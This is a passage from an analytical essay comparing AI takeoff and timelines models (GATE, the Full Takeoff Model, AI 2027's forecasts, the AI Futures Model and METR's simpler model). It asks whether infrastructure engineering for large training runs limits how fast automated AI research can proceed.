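Epoch AI, which published Owen's interviews, released its own model in 2025. *GATE* (2025) describes the model's three parts. The first converts investment into effective compute, the second converts effective compute into the share of economic tasks that AI can do, and the third calculates the resulting economic output. A simulated planner decides how much of that output to reinvest in AI to maximise consumption over time.

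The first part includes research. Spending on software research makes algorithms more efficient and spending on hardware research makes chips better, both with diminishing returns. Automation helps research by making the economy richer, which leaves more money to spend on it.

AI Futures Project describes both GATE and the Full Takeoff Model as splitting AI research into many tasks and combining them with experiment compute. That description fits Davidson's Full Takeoff Model well, but Epoch's overview of GATE applies the tasks to the whole economy and represents research as an amount of money.

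Experiments aren't a separate category in that overview. The planner divides compute between training AI systems and running them, and the cost of experiments is presumably part of the research budget. An infrastructure engineer's work would then be another expense in that budget, as useful per dollar as anything else in it. If coding became free and infrastructure didn't, the research part of GATE couldn't represent the change.

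In GATE, expanding the stock of chips and data centres quickly costs more than expanding it slowly, and the planner takes this into account. This cost resembles an infrastructure problem, but it covers acquiring the machines, not the later job of getting a large run to work on them.

GATE models partial automation in more detail. AI can take over more tasks or run more copies on the tasks it already does. More compute also lets a model think for longer and so do harder tasks. GATE covers two extremes for displaced workers, in which either everyone moves smoothly to the remaining tasks or everyone leaves the workforce for good. Epoch left out intermediate cases to keep the analysis clear. A laboratory would be an intermediate case, since some of its coders could learn to run clusters and others would not.

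Thinking for longer also makes up for a lack of skill less well in infrastructure than in coding. Davidson, whose framework has a similar trade-off, cites an OpenAI result in which producing 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. This works because checking a solution takes little compute, whereas checking 100 ways to configure a run on 10,000 chips would require using those chips.

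According to Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025), the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even on conservative assumptions. Economic growth during that period would be 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Epoch cautions that the model assumes every task becomes automatable with enough compute and innovation, and that AI without a body can replace people at all of them. At the model's default settings, its planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, which Epoch calls unrealistic. Epoch recommends treating the results as qualitative.

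### What ordering tasks by compute hides

Both models order tasks by how much compute AI needs to do them. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI automates a task when the largest training run passes the task's threshold and there are enough chips to run the AI in sufficient numbers. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* estimates the thresholds for 20% and 100% automation and fills in the others by what he calls "a pretty hacky method". He calls the spread of the thresholds hugely important and very uncertain.

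Neither model distinguishes small experiments from large ones. Software research in the Full Takeoff Model draws on one total of physical compute, so a thousand runs on ten chips count the same as one run on ten thousand, though only the large run needs a team to keep it running. GATE reduces algorithmic progress to a single number, and *GATE* lists among its limitations that it does not capture how improvements vary across scales of computation. Laboratories run large experiments because of this variation.

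The queue also implies that enough compute can overcome any obstacle to automation. If AI can't manage clusters because laboratories keep their records of failed runs private, for example, training it on ten times as much public text might not help, while a month of practice on a real cluster might. Davidson lists data and training environments among his model's omissions. He thinks adding them could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how long they take to build up.

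He defends the approach partly on the grounds that, of the mainstream growth models, most of which he had reviewed, the task-based kind was the most promising. It shows how much has been automated and how strongly the remaining tasks limit total output. When AI automates some tasks, the others become more important, much as education and healthcare have grown as shares of the economy while farming has shrunk. He argues that this can also represent new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Infrastructure engineering would become more important in the same way as AI took over the coding, so the model captures the bottleneck even though it doesn't include it by name. He would also say that the kind of work matters, since he gives tasks different thresholds because of reliability, data and ease of checking.

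The *Takeoff speeds report* makes another argument that applies directly to infrastructure. In a simple example, there are 100 small skills, and each job needs 90 of them. AI acquires the skills one at a time in random order, and automating part of a job becomes practical only once AI has 80 of that job's 90 skills. On average, AI reaches that point after acquiring about 89 of the 100 skills, and it can do the whole job only after acquiring about all 100. Because the jobs share most of their skills, AI takes over nearly all of them at about the same time.

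Coding and infrastructure engineering overlap a great deal, as the PyTorch bug in the GPT-4.5 run showed. If the overlap is as large as in Davidson's example, there would be almost no period in which AI did all the coding but none of the infrastructure engineering. But the example assumes that AI learns skills in a random order. If the last skills AI learns are a few that only infrastructure engineering needs, such as deciding from incomplete evidence whether to stop a very expensive run, AI could automate coding long before infrastructure engineering. Neither model contains evidence on the order in which AI will learn these skills.

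Davidson also expects little delay in using AI for AI research, since laboratories face fewer regulations and fewer reluctant customers there than in the wider economy. This is reasonable with respect to outside obstacles, but a laboratory's willingness to let an AI system run a cluster depends more on how much damage a mistake could do, and an error in a small test does much less damage than one that stops 16,000 GPUs.

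*GATE* uses a fixed set of tasks and a simple automation rule. Epoch acknowledges that a more realistic rule would capture differences between routine and non-routine work, but would also complicate the model. These simplifications are sensible for studying world economic growth, which is GATE's purpose, but they make it a poor guide to one occupation inside a few companies.

### How the dates moved

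In Davidson's simulations with varied inputs, the median year for AI that could readily automate every cognitive task was 2043. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies another version, gives 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. According to AI Futures Project, the model gave 2040 with Davidson's chosen settings, but compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with the newer data the median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

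Davidson deliberately chose a conservative rate of algorithmic progress. Following an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that software efficiency doubled every two and a half years, though most measurements in particular fields showed a doubling every one to two years. He estimated that a faster rate would bring the forecast date forward by two to five years.

These revisions bring forward the date at which AI takes over infrastructure engineering by as much as every other date, although the new data do not cover infrastructure. Faster growth in compute leaves the order in which tasks are automated unchanged, but it can shorten the time between one task and the next. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, the median date came forward to 2033 and the median takeoff for research tasks fell from 4.3 years to 3.7. The new dates reflect only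 measurements of how quickly chips and algorithms were improving, so they are not evidence that the infrastructure bottleneck has become less of a worry.

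## AI 2027 and its superhuman coder

AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and, by the end of that year, a superintelligence that is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. Davidson ranked unnamed tasks by the compute AI would need for them, whereas AI 2027 names the abilities it forecasts AI will gain and gives rough estimates of how long each will take, so a reader can check whether infrastructure engineering is among them.

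Two forecasts accompany the story. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes it arrives in March 2027 and estimates how fast AI improves after that. The forecasters considered 2027 one of the most likely years, but their overall medians were later: 2030 for Eli Lifland, 2028 for Nikola Jurkovic and 2033 for three professional forecasters at FutureSearch. AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with a revised model in December 2025.

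### What the superhuman coder can do

A company has a superhuman coder when 5% of its compute could run 30 AI agents for every human researcher, with each agent completing AI research coding tasks, on average, 30 times faster than the company's best coder. A company with 1,000 researchers would need to be able to run 30,000 agents, each taking an average of one hour to finish a task that takes the best coder 30 hours. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect companies to be using about 5% of their compute for automated research by then.

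In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave a plainer version of the definition. Under it, an AI is a superhuman coder if a company would be just as happy with the AI as with 30 copies of each of its human coders, all sped up 30 times.

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into experiment selection, which means coming up with ideas, ranking them and interpreting results, and experiment implementation, which means "coding up, running and monitoring experiments". The superhuman coder is as good as the best people at implementation, which includes launching a large run, watching it and restarting it after a crash. They therefore assume that AI has automated infrastructure engineering by the time it reaches this milestone, except perhaps for physical work on the machines.

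AI 2027 forecasts that AI will master implementing experiments before choosing them, because examples of code are plentiful and code is easier to check than a choice of experiment. This reasoning applies much better to writing a script than to running a large job. Owen's interviewees said that researchers publish little about running large jobs, and testing a fix for a fault that appears only on thousands of chips requires thousands of chips.

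### Infrastructure priced in months

Lifland and Jurkovic use two methods to forecast when the superhuman coder will arrive. One extends the trend in how long a task AI can complete, without modeling any skill separately. The other, which Lifland trusts more, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks such as writing training scripts and speeding up code. People worked on each task for up to eight hours. The forecasters list the gaps that would remain between AI roughly matching the best human score and AI replacing a company's coders. They estimate how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of AI progress.

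| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| **Parallel projects** | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| **Specialization** | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The figures are medians, with 80% intervals in brackets for the two gaps closest to infrastructure. The FutureSearch column combines two forecasters.

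AI closes the parallel-projects gap when it can work on several codebases that depend on one another, and the first example is a large-scale training pipeline. It closes the specialization gap when it can do the same on "the exact projects pursued within AGI companies". The two gaps together come to 3.1 months for Lifland, 1.6 for Jurkovic and 4.4 for FutureSearch. That is between 5% and 7% of the sum of each forecaster's medians, though adding medians gives only a rough total.

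The forecasters give brief reasons for such small numbers. On parallel projects, Lifland's best guess is that AI able to do very long research tasks across 100,000 lines of code already has most of the skills it needs. FutureSearch's forecasters agree, and add that learning to work without ready-made tests should help with projects that interact in complicated ways. Jurkovic gives no reason. Lifland writes that specialization "feels a little harder than parallel projects". Jurkovic argues that companies can already adapt a model to their internal tasks fairly easily, and that AI will probably be at its best on tasks close to AI research. FutureSearch expects the earlier milestones and a general rise in ability to make specialization easy.

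These reasons are all about code, and none of the forecasters discusses hardware that fails at random, evidence that takes days to accumulate, or mistakes that stop thousands of chips. An AI system could close the parallel-projects gap by writing a training pipeline that fits with the company's other software, without keeping a training run going on it. The specialization gap comes closer to covering this work, since the projects inside a leading company include its largest runs. Jurkovic's argument has some force here because a laboratory can train on private logs of its own failures. But a laboratory does only a few very large runs a year, so the logs contain few examples of the hardest faults.

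The last row is meant to cover difficulties like these, and its intervals are wide, reaching 30 months for Lifland and almost 59 for FutureSearch. But it also has to cover everything else the forecasters overlooked.

A much larger infrastructure gap would delay the milestone by less than the months of work it adds, because the simulation speeds up progress as AI closes the gaps. Suppose Lifland had given specialization 12 months instead of 1.7. By the simulation's intended formula, with a speedup that rises from 1.1 to Lifland's 8.5, AI two thirds of the way to the milestone makes algorithmic progress about 2.8 times faster. Algorithms account for half of progress at the 2024 rate and compute for the other half, so overall progress is about 1.9 times faster. The extra ten months of work would then take between five and six months of calendar time.

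### How 100 times faster coding becomes a speedup of 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland start from a typical month at a leading company before the superhuman coder exists. Most of the compute goes to one big training run. Several teams share the rest, and each does one small training run a week. Between these runs, they do even smaller warm-up runs to test and debug their code. Ideas that do well move up to larger tests and eventually into the big run. The chips are rarely idle, because when one team is writing code, another team's experiment is using them.

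In this account, the big run uses most of the compute, but nobody is assigned to prepare or look after it. The superhuman coder improves only the small runs around it.

By definition, the superhuman coder works 30 times faster than the best human coder. It also exists in many more copies, and every copy is as good as the best coder rather than the average one, so the forecasters say coding goes about 100 times faster. They expect research as a whole to speed up far less, because researchers must still wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to do next. They estimate the overall speedup by multiplying five factors.

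| Factor | Range | Dependence on infrastructure work |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5–3 | High: the cluster keeps switching between large jobs |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2–2 | Low, though there are more runs to launch |
| Less waste | 1.2–2 | High: someone has to watch and stop runs |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1–1.5 | Low |
| Lack of diversity among AI copies | 0.8–1 | None |

The last column is an assessment of the forecasters' descriptions and isn't part of their estimate.

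Flexible prioritisation is the largest factor. Suppose a company gives its most important team 20% of its compute. Giving that team all the compute today would make it only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote the next experiment. If AI wrote the code almost instantly, the next experiment could start soon after the last one finished, and the team might work five times faster. The company could then concentrate its compute on whatever mattered most at the time.

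Once code takes little effort to write, teams can also look for ways to learn the same thing from a smaller run, or choose lines of research that need little compute. They can waste less compute by checking every experiment for bugs beforehand, using the chips more fully, and watching runs as they happen. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that even medium-sized experiments at leading companies often run overnight with nobody watching. Teams can also run more complex experiments that test more variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations. The fifth factor is a penalty, because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, while a human engineer can ask a colleague with a different background.

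Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the five ranges gives 5.8. The forecasters get the same result, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10, but settle on 5, which they call a guess. In their separate estimates for the timelines forecast, Jurkovic chose 5.5 (80% interval of 2 to 20) and Lifland chose 8.5 (80% interval of 2.5 to 40).

There is some evidence that multiplying factors this way overestimates the speedup. When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the method to the next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher that also matches the best people at choosing experiments, it gave a speedup of 417. They thought this was too high and used 25, mostly because of surveys. They also looked at five researchers interviewed by Forethought, whose estimates for separate factors multiplied to about 14 on average, but who gave an average of about 5 when asked directly for the overall speedup.

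Two of the factors, flexible prioritisation and less waste, depend heavily on infrastructure engineering. If people still had to launch and watch the runs, and the company gained nothing from either factor, the remaining factors would multiply to about 1.8. If it lost only the gain from less waste, the product would be 3.8. These are extreme cases, because AI that writes code could still check it for bugs before a run. But much of the full product of 5 comes from launching and managing runs better rather than from writing code.

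### Newman's objection

The blogger Steve Newman considers AI 2027 the best-researched argument for short timelines. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* (2025), he argues that speedups of hundreds or thousands of times are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every part of the work. He thinks the forecasters oversimplify AI research by reducing it almost entirely to designing, running and interpreting experiments. His own list also includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, safety testing and managing training runs. If some of these are hard to automate, they will limit the speed of the whole process.

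Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a similar objection. They imagine AI that is very good at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time. If the AI picks experiments that are ten times more valuable, progress can go far more than twice as fast, even though Amdahl's law seems to cap the speedup at 2. Newman replies that research progress isn't simply the product of how well each activity goes, and that skill at choosing experiments will probably arrive well after skill at implementing them.

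The forecasters are right that choosing better experiments can make up for slow implementation. If people can launch only four large runs a month, doubling the value of each run doubles what the laboratory learns. But this doesn't help at the superhuman-coder stage, which doesn't require AI to choose experiments better than people do. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the first superhuman coder will have at least the median research taste of researchers at a leading company, which is unlikely to make each run much more valuable.

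One commenter on the essay pointed out that somebody has to reserve time on thousands of GPUs across several cloud providers, lay out the network, check firmware, stress-test the machines and replace the parts that fail. The commenter thought AI might well manage to launch jobs through standard cluster software, but expected the first phase of a large run to need people. As an example, the commenter said the GPT-4.5 run was meant to take a month or two and took over a year. The notes on OpenAI's own conversation don't support that, since the year they describe came before the launch.

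Another commenter divided the work of building models into six kinds, separating physical computing infrastructure from maintaining the software for training on many machines. This commenter thought that even a narrow definition of a superhuman coder and researcher would cover the software, but found the physical work harder to place. The division is helpful because much of what the first commenter listed is physical, while most of the infrastructure engineering in the GPT-4.5 and Llama 3 accounts involved working with code and logs.

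### The weakest skill

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Newman that each AI 2027 milestone depends on AI's weakest relevant skill. On his reading, a superhuman coder has to beat all research engineers at all pure research-engineering tasks, so an AI system that writes excellent code but can't keep a training run going is not yet a superhuman coder.

Newman gave an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities and AI gives little help with ten of them, which make up at least 1% of the work. Progress could then be at most 100 times faster. Greenblatt answered that AI merely as good as people at those ten activities would still do them 30 times faster, which raises the cap to 3,000 times. He also argued that many very fast copies of the best mathematicians would speed up pure mathematics enormously, even though it also involves many different activities. If AI research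 is different, he thought, it must be because it needs compute for experiments.

Newman suggested that AI might simply be incompetent at some activities for a while, so more copies and more speed wouldn't help. Greenblatt replied that in that case the AI wouldn't have reached the milestone. Newman accepted this and said his claims about Amdahl's law had rested mainly on misunderstanding the milestones. An AI 2027 author also sided with Greenblatt, but stressed how uncertain the estimates were.

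### Delaying the milestone or capping the speedup

Suppose that AI can do all of a laboratory's coding from March 2027, but needs further progress that would take 12 months at the human pace before it can also prepare and repair large runs. If AI coding alone doubles that pace, AI gains the remaining skill six months later, in September.

On Greenblatt's reading, late infrastructure delays the superhuman coder until September, when it brings a speedup of 5. A reader who takes "coder" literally would say that it arrived in March, but that infrastructure limited the speedup to 2 until September. On both readings, the laboratory made 12 months' worth of progress in those six months.

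A forecast goes wrong when it dates the milestone by coding ability but applies a speedup that requires infrastructure to be automated as well. In the example, a forecaster who did this would count the six months as 30 months of progress instead of 12.

The error would carry over into the takeoff forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman AI researcher. Otherwise, they think people alone would need about four years to get from one to the other. The forecast divides that time by the speedup from AI, as Lifland explained on AXRP. Four years of work would take about ten months at a steady speedup of 5, and two years at a speedup of 2. The forecast's median is about four months, partly because the speedup rises towards 25 along the way.

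Lifland and Jurkovic follow the first reading when they date the milestone, since they require AI to close every gap in the table before it counts as a superhuman coder. Their simulation of the period before the milestone fits neither reading, because the speedup depends on how much of the total distance AI has covered, not on which skills it lacks. Simulated AI that lacked only the ability to run large jobs would get almost the full speedup.

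An error in the code made this worse. With a speedup of 1.1 today and 8.5 at the milestone, the forecasters meant the speedup halfway there to be 1.87, but the program calculated 3.06. They reported the mistake in December 2025 and estimated that it had made the median date for the superhuman coder about nine months earlier. Lifland also told AXRP that the old model had ignored diminishing returns, meaning that each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. He had partly corrected for that in May 2025, and estimated that the correction made his median by this method about eight months later. With his other changes that month, the median went from December 2028 to March 2030. Both errors had made the model overestimate the speed of partly automated research.

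### Whether the reply answers the objection

Greenblatt's reply answers Newman's original objection, which was to the speedups of 25 and above, because if AI is better than people at every activity, people no longer hold up any of the work. It is a much weaker defense of the speedup of 5. Greenblatt conceded that uneven abilities affect the speedup from superhuman coders, though he wasn't sure this would make a huge difference to the overall result. The discussion then returned to the later milestones, so nobody worked out how much infrastructure would matter at the first one.

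The written definition is also looser than the weakest-skill reading. The agents have to be 30 times faster "on average", so whether they qualify depends on the type of average. Suppose infrastructure takes 10% of research engineers' hours, AI doesn't help with it, and AI does everything else 100 times faster. The average speedup, weighted by hours, is about 90, but total hours fall only by a factor of 9.2, which is short of 30. To cut total hours by a factor of 30, the work that AI can't speed up must take less than a thirtieth of the engineers' time, or about 3%.

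One AI 2027 author loosened the strict reading further. He said the superhuman AI researcher, and the systems at the other milestones, might be worse than people at a few activities, as long as they weren't much worse. Greenblatt agreed, provided those activities weren't bottlenecks, and allowed that his statement about superhuman coders was perhaps too strong. This leaves the status of infrastructure open, because whether it is a bottleneck is in dispute.

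Even the strict reading covers only skill and thinking speed. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude waiting for experiments and other non-cognitive delays from their measure of how fast the superhuman coder completes a task. In the earlier example of a new run with 20 faults that appear one after another, an AI system that diagnosed every fault in a minute would easily count as 30 times faster than an engineer who took an hour, yet the run would still need five days to become stable. The forecasters recognise that waiting limits the overall speedup, which is why they reduce 100 to 5, but none of their five factors represents a chain of faults.

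Infrastructure is less of a problem for the takeoff forecast because Kokotajlo and Lifland hold the supply of chips fixed and define the speedup as faster algorithmic progress with almost no growth in compute. That excludes new data centres, power lines and record-sized clusters, and so most of the physical work on the commenter's list. OpenAI's difficulties with GPT-4.5 came largely from training at a new size across several clusters, and a laboratory using its existing chips would avoid many of them. It would still have to adapt its training software whenever a new algorithm divided the calculation among the chips differently. The timelines forecast doesn't avoid these problems, because its months of progress include the recent growth in compute.

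The remaining objection concerns how long after coding AI will learn infrastructure engineering. In the discussion under Newman's essay, an AI 2027 author argued that the wait would be short because coding projects that take people months are vague and hard to check along the way, so AI able to do them would need general skills that carry over to other vague work. Tracing a fault through a cluster calls for many of the same skills. But an agent can practise a months-long coding project many times on a few chips, whereas practising on a large run uses compute that the laboratory wanted for research. If that slows the learning, the forecasters' combined allowance of roughly two to four months for parallel projects and specialization is too short.

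## The AI Futures Model, its automated coder, and METR's simpler version

AI 2027's timelines forecast counted only labour as an input to software progress. The AI Futures Model, which replaced it in December 2025, also counts experiment compute, the computing power a laboratory spends on testing ideas. One of its equations describes how coding and compute combine to produce experiments. If the model accounts for infrastructure engineering, it should do so in that equation.

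The simulation has three stages. AI first automates coding, then catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, and then improves itself without people. The AI Futures Project uses the same formulas for all three stages.

### The automated coder

The first stage ends when a laboratory has an automated coder. Under the December definition, it has one if it could remove all its human coders and still work as fast as it would with those coders and no AI, using at most 5% of its compute to run the AI. Under the simpler definition in the 2026 updates, it has one if it would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Both definitions are easier to meet than AI 2027's superhuman coder, which had to match 30 sped-up copies of every coder.

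The definition compares totals, so it seems to allow an AI system that writes enormous amounts of code but fails at some smaller part of the job. The equations don't allow this. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, summarised them in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model treats coding as a continuous range of tasks and combines them with a CES function:

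L = [∫ Gᵢ^ρ di]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

Here Gᵢ is the work that people and AI together put into task i. When ρ is below zero, L is zero if any fixed share of the tasks gets no work. AI that could do 99% of coding tasks and none of the rest would produce no coding labour on its own, so it couldn't be an automated coder. If keeping a large run going counts as coding, an automated coder can do it by definition.

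In the AI Futures Model, the share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effective compute grows. The curve levels off at 105%, so it crosses 100% at a definite point, which is where AI Futures Project places the automated coder. The forecasters chose a ceiling above 100% because a curve levelling off at 100% would never reach it and would always leave some important tasks that people do better than AI, which they find unrealistic.

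Kwa calls the 105% ceiling "somewhat arbitrary". With that ceiling, going from 95% to 100% of tasks takes about a third as much progress (measured by the logarithm of effective compute) as going from 50% to 95%. If the curve levelled off at 101%, it would take about two thirds as much. The ceiling therefore affects how long AI does nearly all the coding while people do the rest, which is when a shortage of infrastructure engineers would matter most.

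In December the forecasters estimated when an automated coder would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizon to a threshold they judged sufficient. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo set his threshold at three years of human work at an 80% success rate, and Lifland set his at well over a century. Kwa thought AI would need far less than either before experiments and research taste became the bottleneck. One forecaster agreed that 125 years was too much, but another commenter defended long thresholds as an allowance for tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and don't write down.

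Owen's interviews suggested that infrastructure engineering depends heavily on such knowledge. A reader who thinks AI will learn to run clusters late could therefore build that belief into the December model only by raising the threshold. This is a crude adjustment, because a higher threshold delays the automation of all coding, not just infrastructure work.

### From code to software progress

Once the model has the amount of coding labour, L, it calculates software progress in the steps below, where C is experiment compute.

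| Step | Formula | Default value |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for working in parallel | L^λ | λ = 0.5 |
| Diminishing returns to compute | C^ζ | ζ = 0.65 |
| Experiment throughput | X = [α(C^ζ)^ρ + (1 − α)(L^λ)^ρ]^(1/ρ) | ρ = −0.155 |
| Research effort | X × T | T (research taste) = 1 for a median researcher, 3.7 for one at the 99.9th percentile |
| Growth of software efficiency, S | dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research effort | β sets how fast ideas get harder to find |
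| Effective compute | training compute × S | |

A tenfold increase in coding labour counts as a 3.2-fold increase, and a tenfold increase in compute as a 4.5-fold increase. The substitution parameter ρ between labour and compute is −0.155, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of zero, so each can largely make up for a shortage of the other over moderate ranges. Coding tasks, with a ρ of −2, are much harder to substitute for one another.

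T is the average research taste of the laboratory's researchers, and AI replaces every researcher it outperforms. Because taste multiplies throughput, a laboratory that completes half as much experimentation must choose and interpret its experiments twice as well to keep the same pace. Better software then raises effective compute, AI can do more of the coding tasks, and the calculation repeats.

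Kwa's summary doesn't give the value of α, the weight on compute, but α can be inferred from the forecasters' 90% interval for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour, which the summary gives as 2 to 201 times the normal pace. If today's labour and compute are both set to 1, the pace with unlimited coding labour is α^(1/ρ). The geometric mean of the interval's two ends is 20, which implies an α of about 0.63, and the ends themselves imply 0.90 and 0.44. The next table uses these inferred weights, with compute and taste held constant.

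| Coding labour | Throughput if the limit is 2 | If the limit is 20 | If the limit is 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.1× | 1.5× | 1.9× |
| 32× | 1.2× | 1.8× | 2.5× |
| 1,000× | 1.3× | 2.9× | 5.5× |
| 1,000,000× | 1.6× | 6.1× | 19× |

The middle column agrees with an estimate the forecasters published separately. In early 2026, their median estimate was that AI was worth having 1.8 times as many software engineers, which gives a speedup of 1.1 by this formula. In a reply to a commenter, one of them also put the current speedup of software research at 1.1.

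By August 2026, the model's median estimate of AI's contribution to coding at the automated-coder milestone was 32 times. If that means 32 times as many engineers, throughput rises by a factor of 1.8. If it means each engineer works 32 times as fast, the speedup is equivalent to having about 1,000 times as many engineers, because the model penalizes parallel work, and throughput rises by a factor of 2.9. Both are well below the fivefold speedup that AI 2027 gave its superhuman coder, though the model adds any gain from better research taste on top.

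### Infrastructure engineering inside coding labour

The AI Futures Model has no separate quantity for infrastructure engineering. The December post says automated coding makes a laboratory faster at "implementing experiments", so the coding tasks presumably include launching and repairing runs. The tasks are unnamed, and the model assigns human coders to whichever ones need them most. In the simulation, any coder can do infrastructure work immediately, so a laboratory can't run short of infrastructure engineers while it has coders to spare.

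Like the Full Takeoff Model, it counts all experiment compute as one total, whatever the size of the runs. Runs also have no length, so if throughput is high enough, the equations allow six runs that depend on one another, and would each take a month, to finish within a few weeks.

The parallel penalty puts no ceiling on the gains from adding engineers, so it doesn't account for waits that extra engineers can't shorten. Kokotajlo acknowledges this in a footnote to the December post, saying he wants to think more about "serial speed bottlenecks" and that the model currently assumes experiment compute will be the bottleneck. In the discussion, Kwa, like Trammell, raised the possibility that AI workers might coordinate better than people, and a forecaster agreed that AI and human labour should ideally have separate penalties.

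### An earlier design with preparation time

An earlier sketch of a takeoff simulation did include the length of experiments. *Pseudocode for the model*, an unsigned and undated note, starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments and gives each one its own times in weeks. The time an experiment takes is:

experiment design + software design + programming + (running time × monitoring factor) + analysis

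AI shortens every part except the running time. The monitoring factor starts at 1 and falls as monitoring improves, so better-monitored runs finish sooner. Ten research teams represent the whole company. Each team can have up to three experiments going and starts a new one only when all the others are running, so it prepares one at a time. Teams with better research taste consider more candidates, then pick the one with the largest expected gain per week of human work.

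Suppose an experiment takes six weeks to design and program, four weeks to run and one week to analyse. If AI does the design, programming and analysis ten times faster, the total falls from 11 weeks to 4.7, a 2.3-fold speedup. Even with unlimited labour, the experiment would take four weeks unless monitoring also improved.

This design could represent infrastructure engineering much more fully than the December model. Cluster preparation would lengthen the time before a run, and repairs would lengthen the run itself through the monitoring factor. According to a footnote, monitoring probably has serial bottlenecks of its own, which the sketch leaves out. The sketch's steps limit the number of experiments per team but not a company's total compute, so it couldn't show teams competing for the same chips.

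The note links to code under the GitHub account uvafan, which also published *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, the code for AI 2027's forecasts. The note's writer mentions discussing a possible change with "Daniel", presumably Kokotajlo. Lifland is the most likely author because he co-wrote both AI 2027 forecasts, but neither the note nor the code page confirms this. AI Futures Project hasn't recorded why it dropped the design. One plausible reason is that the sketch needs a distribution for each of those times, and no laboratory publishes them. The writer had chosen the constants so that a typical simulated history without automation looked roughly right.

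### What experiment compute did to the forecast

With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031 in the new model, compared with January 2027 under AI 2027's method of extending the time-horizon trend. AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years' difference to smaller speedups from partly automated research, and about one year each to updated parameter estimates, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and experiment compute.

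One year is a fairly small change for an input that many researchers consider the main constraint. In the model, AI was speeding up software research by only about 10% at the end of 2025, so a limit on what extra coding can achieve had little effect yet. Experiment compute matters more after the milestone, when AI Futures Project expects further improvements in coding to help less and less because the laboratory runs out of chips for testing. Research taste drives most of the progress at that stage.

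AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also cut his threshold from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If part of that threshold was an allowance for tacit knowledge, he reduced the allowance because of an AI system's coding. None of the reasons listed in the update concerned experiments or clusters.

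### METR's simpler model

Kwa found the AI Futures Model too complicated, with 33 parameters, and too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons. Changing one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 he published an alternative with eight parameters, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Its main equation is:

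dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour, C is compute, S is software efficiency and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated. As in Davidson's model, people move to the tasks that AI can't do, so each of those gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour. Kwa assumes AI does the automated tasks fast enough that nobody waits for them.

Three of Kwa's choices differ from the AI Futures Model in ways that matter for infrastructure. First, f follows an ordinary logistic curve, so AI never automates everything, which Kwa describes as deliberately conservative. Second, he allows no substitution between tasks, so the gain in labour is the ceiling given by Amdahl's law. The AI Futures Model's ρ of −2 allows some substitution and gives a larger gain, as the following figures show for when AI does unlimited work on the automated tasks and people move to the rest.

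| Share of tasks automated | Gain in labour, Kwa | Gain in labour, ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 2.8× |
| 90% | 10× | 32× |
| 99% | 100× | 1,000× |

Third, he combines labour and compute with a Cobb-Douglas function, which works in the opposite direction, because more of either one alone can then raise the pace of research without limit.

Kwa's ranges for the exponents imply an α between roughly 0.1 and 0.35. At 99% automation, the hundredfold gain in labour makes research only 1.6 to 5 times faster on the same chips. Kwa also assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly. At the middle of his ranges, this growth alone raises research output on the order of 100-fold by 2035, far more than the gain in labour does.

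The model's median date for more than 99% automation is in 2032 (late 2032 in the note's introduction, mid-2032 further down). In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The result depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much better AI must become to automate more tasks. Kwa wrote the note in about 15 hours and doesn't put much weight on the exact dates.

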